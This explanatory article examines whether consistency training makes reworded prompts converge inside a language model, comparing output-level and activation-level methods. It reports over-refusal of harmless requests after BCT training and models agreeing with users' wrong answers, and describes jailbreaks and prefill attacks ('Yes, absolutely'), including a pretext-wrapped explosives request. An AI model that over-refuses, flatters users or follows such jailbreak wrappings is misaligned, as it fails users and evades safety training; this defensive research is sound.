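# Does training a language model for consistent answers make paraphrases converge inside it?

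## Two ways to train a model to treat reworded prompts alike

Large language models can answer the same question differently when it is reworded. For example, MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images, answers yes when given a chest X-ray and asked "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs), but no when asked "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same X-ray. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) picked this example from a collection of such reversals for *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. In their ordinary test set, rewording also changed the answer to 23 of 158 yes/no questions.

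The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on checked rewordings of factual and mathematical questions, with random sampling switched off so that any change had to come from the wording. Average accuracy usually moved by no more than five percentage points, because gains and losses cancelled out. On school mathematics, a very small model, Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion parameters, gave conflicting results on 47% of the sets of equivalent questions, the highest rate reported, while GPT-4.1 did so on about 15%. Current rates are probably lower, since all 13 models are older than today's leading systems and bigger models did better within the Qwen 3 family.

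Developers can train a model until it gives the same answer to both wordings of a prompt. That training might lead the model to run nearly the same computation for both, or the model might still process them differently and correct the answer by some other route. The result may depend on the model and the training method, so the question has to be settled by measuring the particular model.

### What there is inside to compare

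A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer consists mainly of an attention block, which brings information from earlier positions in the text into each position, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each block adds its result to the existing vector instead of replacing it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state, or activation.

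Both questions about the X-ray end in a question mark, and that token starts out as the same vector in both. A few layers up, its hidden states differ, sometimes considerably, because attention has mixed in information from the different words before it. So a comparison of the two questions' hidden states has to specify a token position and a layer.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, with higher scores for tokens more likely to come next. Sadanandan and Behzadan define the margin as the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No". For "Is there pleural effusion?" the margin was 8.75, or odds of roughly 6,000 to 1 in favour of yes. Rewording the question as "Is pleural fluid present?" changed this near-certain yes to a weak no, with a margin of −0.625, or odds of a little under 2 to 1 in favour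 of no.

Developers can change such behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Most of the experiments on consistency use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. It freezes the original weights and places small trainable matrices, called adapters, beside some of them. The adapters that Sadanandan and Behzadan added to MedGemma came to about 0.10% of its parameters. Switching the adapters off also restores the original model. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) therefore run one pass with the adapter off, to get their reference activations, and one with it on. They put adapters only on the attention blocks and kept the MLP weights frozen, and they warn that full fine-tuning may behave differently.

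### Training the answer and training the activations

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, define consistency training as any procedure that pushes a model towards similar outputs or internal representations across related inputs, without labelled answers. This definition does not require the outputs to be correct, so a model trained this way can be consistently wrong. When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma on agreement alone, it ended up answering yes to everything, so they had to add the correct answers to the training signal.

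Output-level consistency training targets only the model's answer. Its main example is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced to stop models from following a user's stated opinion. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared BCT with their own method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. In a post about that work, Irpan and colleagues explain BCT with a sum. The trainer asks the model "What is 2+2?" and keeps its reply, "4". The trainer then adds a misleading remark before the question, that a maths expert usually answers 5, and fine-tunes the model to reply "4" to that version as well. The procedure does not refer to hidden states, so the weights may change in any way that makes the target reply more probable. Gautam and colleagues accordingly describe the internal representations as free to drift.

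Activation-level consistency training acts directly on a model's internal activity. Irpan and colleagues introduced one such method, activation consistency training (ACT). The original model processes the plain question, and the experimenters store its hidden states. The model in training then processes the version with the remark, and the training penalises any difference from the stored states, across all layers. The comparison covers only the shared suffix, the run of identical tokens that ends both prompts (here, the question itself). The training does not score the reply, so any improvement in the answer is a by-product. Gautam and colleagues add two related methods, one that matches attention patterns and one that matches activity inside the MLP blocks.

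Irpan and colleagues say that BCT teaches a model "what to *say*" and ACT teaches it "what to *think*". This distinction is useful if "think" refers only to the model's residual-stream activations. BCT may also change these activations, and in the one training run where Irpan and colleagues tracked the distance between them, it rose under BCT.

Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma to give consistent outputs across paraphrases. The difference in margin between paraphrases shrank by about four fifths, which they took as a sign of more stable internal representations. But the margin is computed from the logits, at the end of the network, so the difference could also have shrunk because the network compensated for representations that still differed.

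### Paraphrases and wrapped prompts

The two questions about pleural fluid are rewordings of each other, but the sum with the misleading remark is not a rewording. Much of the literature uses "consistency" for both cases, but we need separate names for them to answer the question here.

A paraphrase asks the same thing as another prompt in different words. To apply this definition strictly, Faghih and colleagues discard candidates that share too many words with the original, ask a language model whether the two questions request exactly the same information, and use a second model to check that each question implies the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the resulting pairs and agreed that 92–98% matched, depending on the dataset.

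A clean prompt is a plain request. A wrapped prompt is the same request with an added cue that should not change the answer, such as a user's wrong opinion or a role-play story around a forbidden request.

A model can deal with a wrapped prompt by giving less weight to one stretch of text. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, saw signs of this in Gemma-2-2B. Where activation-level training had corrected an answer, the attention heads that normally pick up the cue attended to it about a fifth less. They note that this evidence is correlational. A paraphrase offers no such shortcut, because the model can't recover "Is there pleural effusion?" from "Is pleural fluid present?" by skipping part of the text. It has to treat different words as equivalent, which looks harder to learn. Success on wrapped prompts is weak evidence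 that a model has learned to do this.

The two kinds of rewording also differ in how easily their hidden states can be compared. A clean prompt and its wrapped version often end in the same long run of tokens, so an experimenter can compare hidden states there position by position. Two paraphrases may share only a question mark and the formatting that closes the user's turn. For the earlier tokens, the experimenter has to average the hidden states or match them up, and the choice of method can affect the result.

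A true paraphrase should get the same answer by definition, but expecting the same answer to a wrapped prompt depends on someone's judgment that the added cue is irrelevant, which can be doubtful. In one pair that Africa and Mani print, the original prompt asks what to do with a small emergency fund, and the wrapped version adds that the user will accept significant risk for higher returns. A human adviser might reasonably answer the second prompt differently. Cues can also be correct. When Gupta and colleagues trained two models with four consistency methods, a hint naming the right answer lost about as much influence as a hint naming a wrong one.

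Adding a cue and rewording a prompt can overlap. In another of Africa and Mani's pairs, one prompt asks for a greatest common divisor and the other presents a user's wrong attempt at the same problem, so the cue and the wording both change. But most of the direct evidence on what consistency training does to hidden states comes from prompts with an added cue, and applying it to paraphrases requires an extra assumption.

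### What could happen between the first layer and the answer

If output-level training gets MedGemma to answer yes to both questions about pleural fluid, at least three different changes inside the model could explain the result.

One possibility is early merging. The two wordings start with different hidden states because their tokens differ, but over the early or middle layers the hidden states at the final position move close together, and the model then processes both in much the same way. An experimenter would see the distance between the two prompts fall partway through the layers and stay small. Training could also bring *all* hidden states closer together, including those of unrelated questions, so convergence here means that the distance between equivalent prompts falls relative to the distance between unrelated ones.

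In late correction, the wordings stay about as far apart as before through most of the layers, and only the last few bring the answers into line. A provisional answer read from the middle of the network would still lean towards no for "Is pleural fluid present?" The distance between wordings would fall only near the very end, if at all. Most of the training's effect would be in the last layers, so copying them from the trained model into the original should reproduce much of the new behaviour. Gupta and colleagues ran a roughly similar test on wrapped prompts, copying attention weights one block of layers at a time. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained by BCT, copying the weights from the layers after the heads that carry the cue reproduced about a quarter of the improvement, compared with at most 8% for ACT. This is only a hint of some later correction, because those layers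 include more than the last few and the Llama result rests on a single training run.

The remaining possibility is a mid-layer correction. The two prompts' hidden states stay apart, but training adds a component to the residual stream in the middle layers, which later layers turn into the same answer for both. Distance alone would not distinguish this from late correction, because in both cases the hidden states are still far apart in the middle layers. Blocking the added component in a middle layer could distinguish them, since the old answer should return if the correction happens there. Gautam and colleagues report a similar result for Gemma-3-4B on prompts containing a user's wrong suggestion. Blocking the shift from training, at any of the intermediate layers they tried, removed essentially all of its steering effect, for BCT as well as for the activation-level methods. However, the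 BCT shift pointed in a different direction from the others. They do not claim to have established the full causal mechanism, or that the pattern holds for other models.

A real model may well do both, representing some wordings the same way internally while keeping others distinct and learning to give them the same answer. Its answers to the training prompts would look the same whether it did one, the other, or both.

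The difference matters when the prompts change. If equivalent wordings merge early, a wording that was not in the training data has a fair chance of merging with them, whereas a correction tied to features of the training prompts may not activate. Training on activations does not guarantee that the effect will carry over to new prompts either. Gupta and colleagues trained with the cue at the front of the prompt, and when they moved it to the end, ACT removed less than a tenth of the errors the cue caused. The difference also matters for oversight. A monitor that uses hidden states to detect harmful requests, for example, may detect one wording and miss another if the model still represents the two differently.

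## Why equal answers do not require equal hidden states

An output loss depends on how the model turns its final hidden state into probabilities for the next token, a process described in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026). A normalisation step first divides the state by its overall size and rescales each coordinate. The model then computes a logit for each token by taking the dot product of the normalised state with that token's vector in the unembedding matrix. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities using only the differences between them, so adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities.

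Different hidden states can come out of these steps with the same logits. Take a toy model whose state has three coordinates and whose vocabulary has two tokens. The first coordinate is the logit for "Yes", the second is the logit for "No", and nothing reads the third. One wording of a question leads to the state (2, 0, 5) and another to (2, 0, −5). Both give logits of 2 and 0, so "Yes" gets a probability of about 88% either way. A loss that compares the two predictions is exactly zero, and training has nothing left to correct, although the states are 10 apart. (The toy leaves out normalisation, but the two states have the same length, so dividing by size would not separate them.)

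The loss does constrain the hidden states. If the probabilities match, the states must agree in the directions that the unembedding reads, up to a constant added to all the logits. The state (3, 1, 5) would also give the same probabilities, because its logits also differ by 2. Matching only the answer requires even less agreement. The state (9, 0, −5) gives "Yes" a probability of 99.99% instead of 88%, and the model still answers yes. BCT rewards a high probability for the tokens of the target reply, and states across a large region of the space produce one.

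### How much room a real model has

With a real vocabulary, hidden states have less room to differ without changing the output than they do in the toy example. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, maps 768 coordinates to 50,257 logits, so almost any change to the state changes some logit. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) assume that the differences between token vectors span the whole space, a condition that such models easily meet. They use it to compare two models, but the algebra also works for two prompts in one model. If two normalised states give exactly the same probabilities for every token, the difference between the states is at right angles to every difference between token vectors. Because those differences span the space, only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them, so the two states are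 identical. Before normalisation, the states can differ only in their overall length and, in some models, in the average of their coordinates.

Training never reaches exact equality, though, and near-equality guarantees much less. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models' predictions can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure, even when no linear map comes close to turning one model's hidden states into the other's. Their construction lengthens the token vectors until the best-matching token takes nearly all the probability. Both models then approach the same confident answers, while their hidden states do not change. The theorem is about pairs of models, but confidence can hide differences between two prompts' hidden states in the same way.

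Some directions of the hidden state also have very little effect on the logits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) ranks the directions of GPT-2's hidden state by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them, and reports a sharp drop to almost zero around the 755th of 768. Certain neurons write almost exclusively to the last few. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) uses a wider definition from earlier work by Cancedda, which calls the weakest 5% of directions the dark space. Cancedda found that the hidden state of the token that opens every text lies almost entirely in this space, so models do store large vectors in directions that barely affect the logits. The hidden states of two wordings could differ in these directions too.

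Changes along these directions can still affect the model's predictions, however. Xu took the final hidden state in ten models and replaced its component in the weakest 5% of directions with an average from other documents. The logits moved less than they did under random changes of the same length, but the predicted probabilities changed several times as much on average. Logit distance counts every token in the vocabulary equally, whereas the prediction depends on the few plausible candidates, which tend to differ along the weak directions. The effect varied widely across documents, and the prediction changed more than under random changes in only 47–68% of them, depending on the model. For a yes/no question, the relevant direction is the one that separates "Yes" from "No", however weakly the unembedding amplifies it.

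A direction in the hidden state can also have no effect on the next token but affect later ones. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026), a single-author preprint, examined 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. On prompts that call for a one-token answer, the region most closely tied to that token had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, out of thousands. Disturbing the highest-variance directions in that region changed the output at once, while disturbing the next group changed it only several tokens later. Two wordings of a question can therefore both produce "Yes" and then lead to different explanations, and training on one-word answers would not penalise the difference.

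### Earlier layers have more freedom

Later layers can compensate for a difference between two states in an earlier layer, but nothing comes after the unembedding to do the same. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out how much freedom this gives in the simplest network with a hidden layer. The network multiplies the input *x* by one matrix to get the hidden state, *h* = *W*₁*x*, and multiplies that by a second matrix to get the output. Some directions of the input vary in the training data but are irrelevant to the task. The first matrix can pass these into the hidden state in almost any way, as long as the second matrix can cancel their effect.

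Two wordings that get the same output differ only along irrelevant directions. It follows from the formulas of Braun and colleagues that their hidden states differ by

*h*₁ − *h*₂ = Γ*P*(*x*₁ − *x*₂),

where *P* keeps the irrelevant part of the input and Γ is a nearly arbitrary matrix. The output loss does not constrain the size of Γ, so the wordings may be close together or far apart. As a demonstration, Braun and colleagues chose weights for which the hidden states of the training items form the shape of an elephant, with the outputs still correct. They then took a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits and reshaped its hidden states for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing a single predicted label on the training set. These networks are tiny next to a language model, but a language model has more layers in which to compensate, not fewer.

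### Equal activations can still give different answers

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that similar representations lead to similar performance on every task computed from them, but that similar performance on one task does not guarantee that the rest of the representation is similar. The first result requires similarity across the whole representation that the answer depends on. ACT compares only the shared suffix, so the result supports activation-level training less than it seems to.

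Suppose ACT worked perfectly on the sum with the misleading remark, so that every token of "What is 2+2?" had the same hidden states at every layer with and without the remark. The last prompt token belongs to the shared suffix, so the first token of the reply would have identical probabilities in both cases. When the model then processes that reply token at a new position, attention can read from everything earlier, including the remark, which the clean prompt does not contain. The two runs can therefore differ from the second reply token onwards, which would not affect a one-letter answer but could change a paragraph of reasoning. Irpan and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why their patching test, which copied clean activations into the run on the wrapped prompt, did not remove every error.

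In practice, training also leaves some distance between the hidden states, even on the suffix, and a small difference can change the answer if it lies in the wrong direction. MedGemma's weak no to "Is pleural fluid present?" had a margin of −0.625, so a shift of just over 0.625 towards "Yes" would reverse it. A shift more than ten times as large would not reverse the near-certain yes to the other wording.

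Irpan and colleagues first tried matching activations at every position, but this made the model's behaviour diverge, so they restricted the loss to the suffix. With paraphrases, this restriction leaves more of the prompt unconstrained. If two wordings share only a question mark and some formatting, an activation loss on the suffix does not directly constrain any of the words that carry the question, and the model can attend to all of them when it generates the reply.

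### The two losses act on different tokens

The formulas show where each method applies its pressure. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the BCT loss as the negative log-probability of the target reply, which is a sum over the reply's tokens:

BCT loss = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | wrapped prompt, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

The ACT loss of Irpan and colleagues averages over suffix tokens *t* and layers *l*, where *h*₀ is a hidden state of the original model:

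ACT loss = average of ‖*h*ₜ,ₗ(wrapped prompt) − *h*₀,ₜ,ₗ(clean prompt)‖²

The ACT and BCT losses overlap at only one position, the last prompt token, where ACT matches the hidden state and BCT scores the prediction of the first reply token. BCT affects earlier prompt tokens indirectly, through attention from later positions. ACT does not score the reply tokens.

Prefill attacks show what happens when the difference between two runs lies entirely in the reply. In such an attack, someone makes a harmful request and also writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Yes, absolutely", for the model to continue. Tokens can attend only to earlier positions, so the prompt's hidden states are exactly the same with and without the planted words. Gautam and colleagues point out that this leaves ACT and its two relatives with almost nothing to train on, while the model's behaviour changes completely.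 BCT, which acts on the planted tokens themselves, removed all of the extra compliance with harmful requests that the attack caused in their tests. (They also added a small amount of ordinary training on refusals, so BCT may not deserve all the credit.)

The hidden states of two wordings may converge at the reply tokens but not at the prompt tokens, or the reverse. Irpan and colleagues measured the rise in activation distance under BCT at prompt tokens, so it doesn't show what happens at the reply tokens. An experimenter can examine those by appending the same reply to both wordings, which also gives paraphrases a longer run of identical tokens to compare.

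### Would training merge the wordings anyway?

Two wordings may merge inside the model even when the loss permits them to stay apart. The best theoretical reason to expect this is that training can favor small weights. Suppose two wordings differ in one input coordinate, +1 for one and −1 for the other, and the first layer copies this coordinate into the hidden state with weight *g*. If the second layer ignores it, the outputs are equal for any *g*, and the hidden states are 2*g* apart. A penalty on squared weights adds *g*² to the loss and pushes *g* to zero, which merges the wordings. Random noise in the weights also favors a small *g*, because the disturbed second layer no longer ignores the coordinate perfectly, and the resulting difference in outputs grows with *g*. Braun and colleagues prove the general result for their linear networks, where the solutions with the smallest weights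 have no Γ term. Noise in the inputs and a requirement to perform well on new data do not have this effect.

Fine-tuning weakens this argument because it starts from a model that is already trained. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) found that networks computing the same function had nearly identical patterns of similarity between their hidden states if they were trained from small random weights, but not if they were trained from large ones. With LoRA, only the adapters can shrink, and a penalty on them favours the smallest change to the original model, which may well be a correction in a later layer. The original *g* stays unless removing it is the smallest change that fixes the answer. The loss also stops driving changes once the target reply is nearly certain, however far apart the paraphrases' hidden states still are.

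An adapter's low rank makes memorising harder, but it is no reason to expect merging rather than a general correction. An adapter of rank 8 can change the output of the matrix beside it in at most eight directions. That is too few for separate fixes for hundreds of wordings, but a single shared correction needs only one. It is also unclear whether capacity was tight in the experiments so far. When Gautam and colleagues raised the rank from 8 to 32 for their attention-matching method, the reduction in bias barely changed (99% against 98%).

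Training many rewordings towards one target also favors a general solution, and the model may already have features it can use for one. Guda found that hidden states cluster by meaning in the region close to the predicted token, but not in the much larger remainder. If both questions about the X-ray already activate a feature for fluid around the lungs, training can strengthen that feature's effect on the answer. The hidden states for the two wordings would then agree in a few important directions and could otherwise remain as different as before.

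On wrapped prompts, a model could take the shortcut of attending less to the cue, which would bring the suffix states closer to those of the clean prompt. Convergence on these prompts would therefore be weak evidence about paraphrases. A lack of convergence would be stronger evidence, since the shortcut would have made convergence easier.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts lead to different hidden states at the last token, and that training preserves this, so paraphrases cannot merge completely. Output-level training most plausibly moves their hidden states together in the directions that determine the answer and leaves them apart in many others. This is an inference from small networks and from the form of the loss, so it needs testing on the model in question.

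### What each outcome predicts

The table gives the predictions for the last prompt token in the trained model. For wrapped prompts, "wording" means whether the cue is present.

| Outcome | Distance between equivalent prompts, relative to unrelated ones | Probes | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early merging | Falls in the early or middle layers and stays low | A probe for the wording gets much worse after the merge, though perhaps not as bad as chance. A probe for the answer gives the same result for both wordings from then on. | Copying middle-layer states from the trained model into the original carries over much of the new behaviour. |
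| Mid-layer correction | Stays high through the middle layers, and may stay high to the end | A probe for the wording keeps working. A probe for the answer gives the same result for both wordings once the correction has taken place. | Copying states from after the correction carries over much of the new behaviour. Blocking the added component brings back the old answer. |
| Late correction | Stays high until the last few layers, and may fall only slightly there | A probe for the wording works almost to the end. A probe for the answer still gives different results in the middle layers. | Copying middle-layer states does little. Copying the last few layers from the trained model into the original reproduces much of the effect. |

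## Training the models to be compared

Testing these predictions requires several copies of one model, each fine-tuned with a different loss. The BCT copy is tested for convergence in its hidden states. The ACT copy is a reference because its loss pulls the hidden states together, which shows how each measurement looks when they have moved closer. The copies should have the same starting weights, prompt pairs and trainable parameters. Otherwise, any of these could cause a difference between their hidden states, instead of the loss.

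### The BCT copy

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced BCT in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* because models often justify an answer that the prompt hinted at without mentioning the hint. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo against one kind of hint reduced biased reasoning by 86% on tasks that were not in the training data, and by 37% on average for other kinds of bias.

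Irpan and colleagues follow this recipe:

1. Write clean prompts and a wrapped version of each. To train against sycophancy (agreeing with a user's wrong opinion), they took multiple-choice questions from three public collections and added a statement that the user prefers an incorrect option.
2. Sample a reply to each clean prompt from the untrained model.
3. Remove pairs in which the clean reply is not worth copying. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, they kept only the harmful requests that the model refused in clean form and answered in wrapped form. This left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model.
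4. Fine-tune the model for one pass through the data to give the clean reply to the wrapped prompt, using the ordinary next-token loss.

In the second step, the replies have to come from the model that is about to be trained. Irpan and colleagues found that training Gemini 2.5 Flash on its own replies lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 90.3% to 89.1%, while training it on replies from GPT-3.5-Turbo lowered it to 66.4%. A model that has lost that much ability will have different hidden states for reasons unrelated to consistency.

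With paraphrases, neither wording is the clean one, so the experimenter has to choose which wording supplies the target. For the two questions about pleural fluid, choosing the one the model gets wrong would train it to answer both incorrectly. Using the majority answer over many wordings reduces this risk. Using a correct label removes it, but the loss then trains accuracy as well as consistency, so the activation-level copies should also be trained with correct labels.

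### The ACT copy and its two relatives

ACT uses the same pairs but not the replies. Its target is the untrained model's hidden states on the clean prompt. These never change during training, so *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) computes them once and stores them. Each training step then needs only one forward and one backward pass over the wrapped prompt. BCT needs a full reply for every clean prompt, and a reasoning model's reply can be thousands of tokens long.

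The ACT loss trains the model's hidden states on the wrapped prompt to match the untrained model's hidden states on the clean prompt. It does not constrain the trained model's hidden states on the clean prompt, which may also have changed. A low ACT loss by itself therefore does not prove that the two prompts converge inside the trained model. Shah and colleagues partly address this with a second loss term on harmless prompts, which uses the same prompt as both the clean and the wrapped version. This term penalises any change from the untrained model's hidden states on those prompts.

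Irpan and colleagues included every layer because of a trial on Gemma 2 2B that involved no training. When they copied hidden states from the clean prompt into the run on the wrapped prompt at every layer, the model avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying at a single middle layer raised the rate to only 65%.

Gautam and colleagues keep the ACT procedure and change what the loss compares. Their MLP consistency training (MLPCT) looks inside the MLP blocks. In the models they use, an MLP block first expands its input *x* into a longer vector of features, *a*, and then projects this back down to the residual stream. The features are

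*a* = SiLU(*W*_gate *x*) ⊙ (*W*_up *x*),

where SiLU is a smooth function that pushes strongly negative numbers to nearly zero and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The loss compares the direction of the two feature vectors:

MLPCT loss = average over layers and matched positions of [1 − cos(*a*_wrapped, *a*_clean)]

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. Since the MLP weights are frozen, training can change *a* only by changing *x*, through what the attention blocks output. The bias rate on Gemma-3-4B fell from 0.532 to 0.036 with adapters on all four of the attention blocks' weight matrices, but only to 0.070 with adapters on two.

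Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares where the model attends. At every position, each attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over that position and the earlier ones. The loss measures how far these distributions differ between the two prompts:

AttCT loss = average over layers, heads and matched positions of JSD(*A*_clean, *A*_wrapped)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from each of the two distributions to their mean. It is zero when the distributions are equal and never exceeds log 2, even if one gives weight to a token to which the other gives none. Anyone who repeats the experiment has to decide how to treat attention to the cue, which has no position in the clean prompt. Giving the cue a weight of zero on the clean side makes the loss penalise attention to it. Dropping the cue's share and rescaling the remaining weights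 to sum to 1 lets a head attend to the cue as much as before.

AttCT is a less direct reference for convergence than ACT, because two runs can attend to the same positions and still retrieve different content from them. MLPCT is more direct than AttCT, though it ignores differences in length.

### Which positions to match

All three losses compare the prompts position by position, so they cannot use the tokens of an added cue, which have no counterpart in the prompt without the cue.

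Training went wrong when Irpan and colleagues matched every position. They do not give a reason, but it is probably that lining up two prompts of different lengths pairs unrelated tokens. The loss then pushes the model toward the same state for a word of the cue as for an unrelated word or a piece of padding. The model could produce matching states only by discarding information about which word it is processing, and it needs that information for everything else.

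To find the shared suffix, one compares the tokens of both prompts backwards from the end until they differ. At least one token always matches, because all prompts end in the same special token. Gautam and colleagues match positions by character offsets, which record the characters that each token covers. In a post about their work, Gautam, Shah and colleagues describe the shared suffix more simply, as the longest common run of tokens at the end.

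The suffix is short when the cue comes last. Irpan and colleagues note that this weakens ACT against jailbreaks that add text at the end, although ACT still reduced them in practice. Matching the shared text before the cue would not help much, because the cue cannot change the hidden states of earlier text. The same is true of the added text in a prefill attack.

The same problem is more severe with paraphrases. Shah and colleagues dealt with it when they trained models to refuse harmful requests however an attacker rewrote them. One pair consists of a blunt request for instructions on making explosives and a version in which a chemistry professor asks about reactive compounds for a safety class. The two requests end in different words, so their shared suffix is only about six tokens, all from the chat template, the fixed markup that surrounds each message. These tokens close the user's turn,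 open the assistant's turn and, in reasoning models, start the reasoning.

With ACT, six token positions were enough to change the models' behaviour. The success rate of requests rewritten with fixed attack templates fell from 62.6% to 0.0% against Qwen3-8B and from 63.2% to 2.4% against Qwen3-1.7B. This is possible because attention gives each of the six tokens access to the whole prompt, and the first token of the reply depends directly on the last of the six.

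The same six tokens may not work for paraphrased questions. Every harmful pair in this training called for a refusal, whereas "Is pleural fluid present?" needs a state that leads to the right answer for one particular X-ray. The rewritten requests are also not true paraphrases, since most of them add a pretext as well as new wording. Still, this training is the closest existing template for an activation-level copy trained on paraphrases. That copy would be limited as a reference because the loss acts directly on only six positions, so convergence at any earlier word would be a by-product.

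### Control copies

The untrained model is the first control. It supplies the starting bias rate and the starting distance between equivalent prompts.

A second copy should get ordinary fine-tuning without a consistency target, because any fine-tuning moves hidden states and this copy shows how much of the movement is generic. Gautam and colleagues trained such a copy on ordinary instructions for their internal comparisons. One of their behavioural experiments shows why this control is useful. They trained Gemma-3-27B to stay calm while a user kept rejecting its answers. On maths puzzles, a judge model rated 89.3% of the untrained model's replies at the twentieth turn as showing high distress. BCT reduced this to zero, and ordinary instruction tuning on the same number of examples reduced it to 46.7%, so nearly half of BCT's apparent benefit on the puzzles needed no consistency target. On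 open-ended requests, however, instruction tuning raised the rate from 62.4% to 78.4%, so a control result from one kind of prompt may not hold for another. A stricter control would train on BCT's target replies but place them after the *clean* prompts, which keeps the text of the replies and removes only their pairing with a different prompt.

Many developers mix ordinary data into the training to protect a model's general abilities. If an experiment does this, every copy of the model should get the same mixture, though it may affect some copies more than others. When Gautam and colleagues interleaved AttCT with a term that kept the model's predictions on general text stable, the held-out bias rate rose from 0.023 without the term to 0.102 at a low ratio and 0.279 at a high one.

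The last copy combines BCT and ACT in one loss. If it behaves like the BCT copy while representing different wordings close together internally, then that behaviour does not require separation, and the output loss allowed any separation in the BCT copy but did not require it. This test works only if both parts of the loss fall during training. Irpan and colleagues gave BCT a weight of 1 and ACT a weight of 0.0001, because even small gradients from an activation loss can change behaviour greatly. They suspect that BCT dominated their combined run as a result. Gautam and colleagues also combined losses, by alternating them or applying one after the other, and found no gain. But they paired the two best methods for each of three models, and these never included BCT, so their runs do not test a combination of output and activation training on sycophancy.

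### What the training did to behaviour

Irpan and colleagues got nearly the same result on sycophancy with BCT and ACT. They measured how often a model avoided the wrong answer that a user had suggested on MMLU questions. The two methods' rates were within 2.5 percentage points of each other on all five models (two from Gemma 2, two from Gemma 3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash). On Gemma 3 4B, the rate rose from 62.1% to 74.0% with BCT and to 73.3% with ACT. Gemini started at 86.0%, so it had less room to improve, and reached 89.2% with BCT and 86.7% with ACT.

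BCT protected against jailbreaks much better than ACT did. Before this training, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 57.5% of the time, averaged over two test sets. ACT reduced this to 38.1%, BCT to 5.7% and the combined loss to 6.6%. But BCT also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked suspicious. It answered about 94% of them before training and 75.5% after BCT, compared with 88.3% after ACT and 75.7% after the combination. The combined model therefore behaved almost the same as the BCT model, as one would expect if the ACT part had little influence.

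Gautam and colleagues found the reverse order when they trained five models against sycophancy. They report the bias rate, which is how often a model picks a wrong answer when the user suggests it, minus how often it picks that answer without the suggestion. In each cell below, the first number is for MMLU questions and the second is for a held-out set of biased prompts.

| Model | Untrained | BCT | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
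|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.520 / 0.436 | 0.524 / 0.418 | 0.001 / 0.021 | 0.013 / 0.009 | 0.039 / 0.104 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.451 / 0.267 | 0.413 / 0.177 | −0.008 / 0.006 | 0.003 / 0.008 | 0.027 / 0.039 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.202 / 0.183 | 0.189 / 0.121 | 0.019 / 0.002 | 0.016 / 0.005 | 0.014 / 0.025 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.378 / 0.252 | 0.242 / 0.133 | −0.002 / 0.015 | 0.086 / 0.001 | 0.072 / 0.041 |
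| Qwen3-8B | 0.198 / 0.309 | 0.245 / 0.331 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.017 / 0.004 | 0.025 / 0.086 |

The three activation-level methods removed most of the bias on every model. BCT helped noticeably on Qwen3-4B, did almost nothing on Gemma-3-4B and made Qwen3-8B slightly worse.

BCT was just as ineffective in their jailbreak runs. The average attack success rate on one test set went from 35% to 36% with BCT and fell to 27% with AttCT. After AttCT, however, Qwen3-4B complied with 27% of the requests in that set, up from 6%. Their ACT averages for jailbreaks are best left aside, because they also state that they did not evaluate ACT on jailbreaks.

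### Why behaviour has to match first

The BCT copy of Gemma-3-4B in the table never learned to give consistent answers, so it cannot show how a model represents equivalent prompts once output-level training has made its answers consistent. If the hidden states for equivalent prompts were close together in the ACT copy and far apart in the BCT copy, they might be far apart only because the BCT training barely worked.

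This is the main problem in the comparison, and it affects published evidence. Gautam and colleagues studied the internals of four trained versions of Gemma 3 4B and found that BCT's correction direction differed from the other three. If these are the models in the table, the difference may be between a model that learned to ignore the cue and one that didn't. Irpan and colleagues tracked activation distances in experiments on Gemma 3 4B in which the best runs of BCT and ACT did equally well. That makes their comparison more informative, though it covers only one model.

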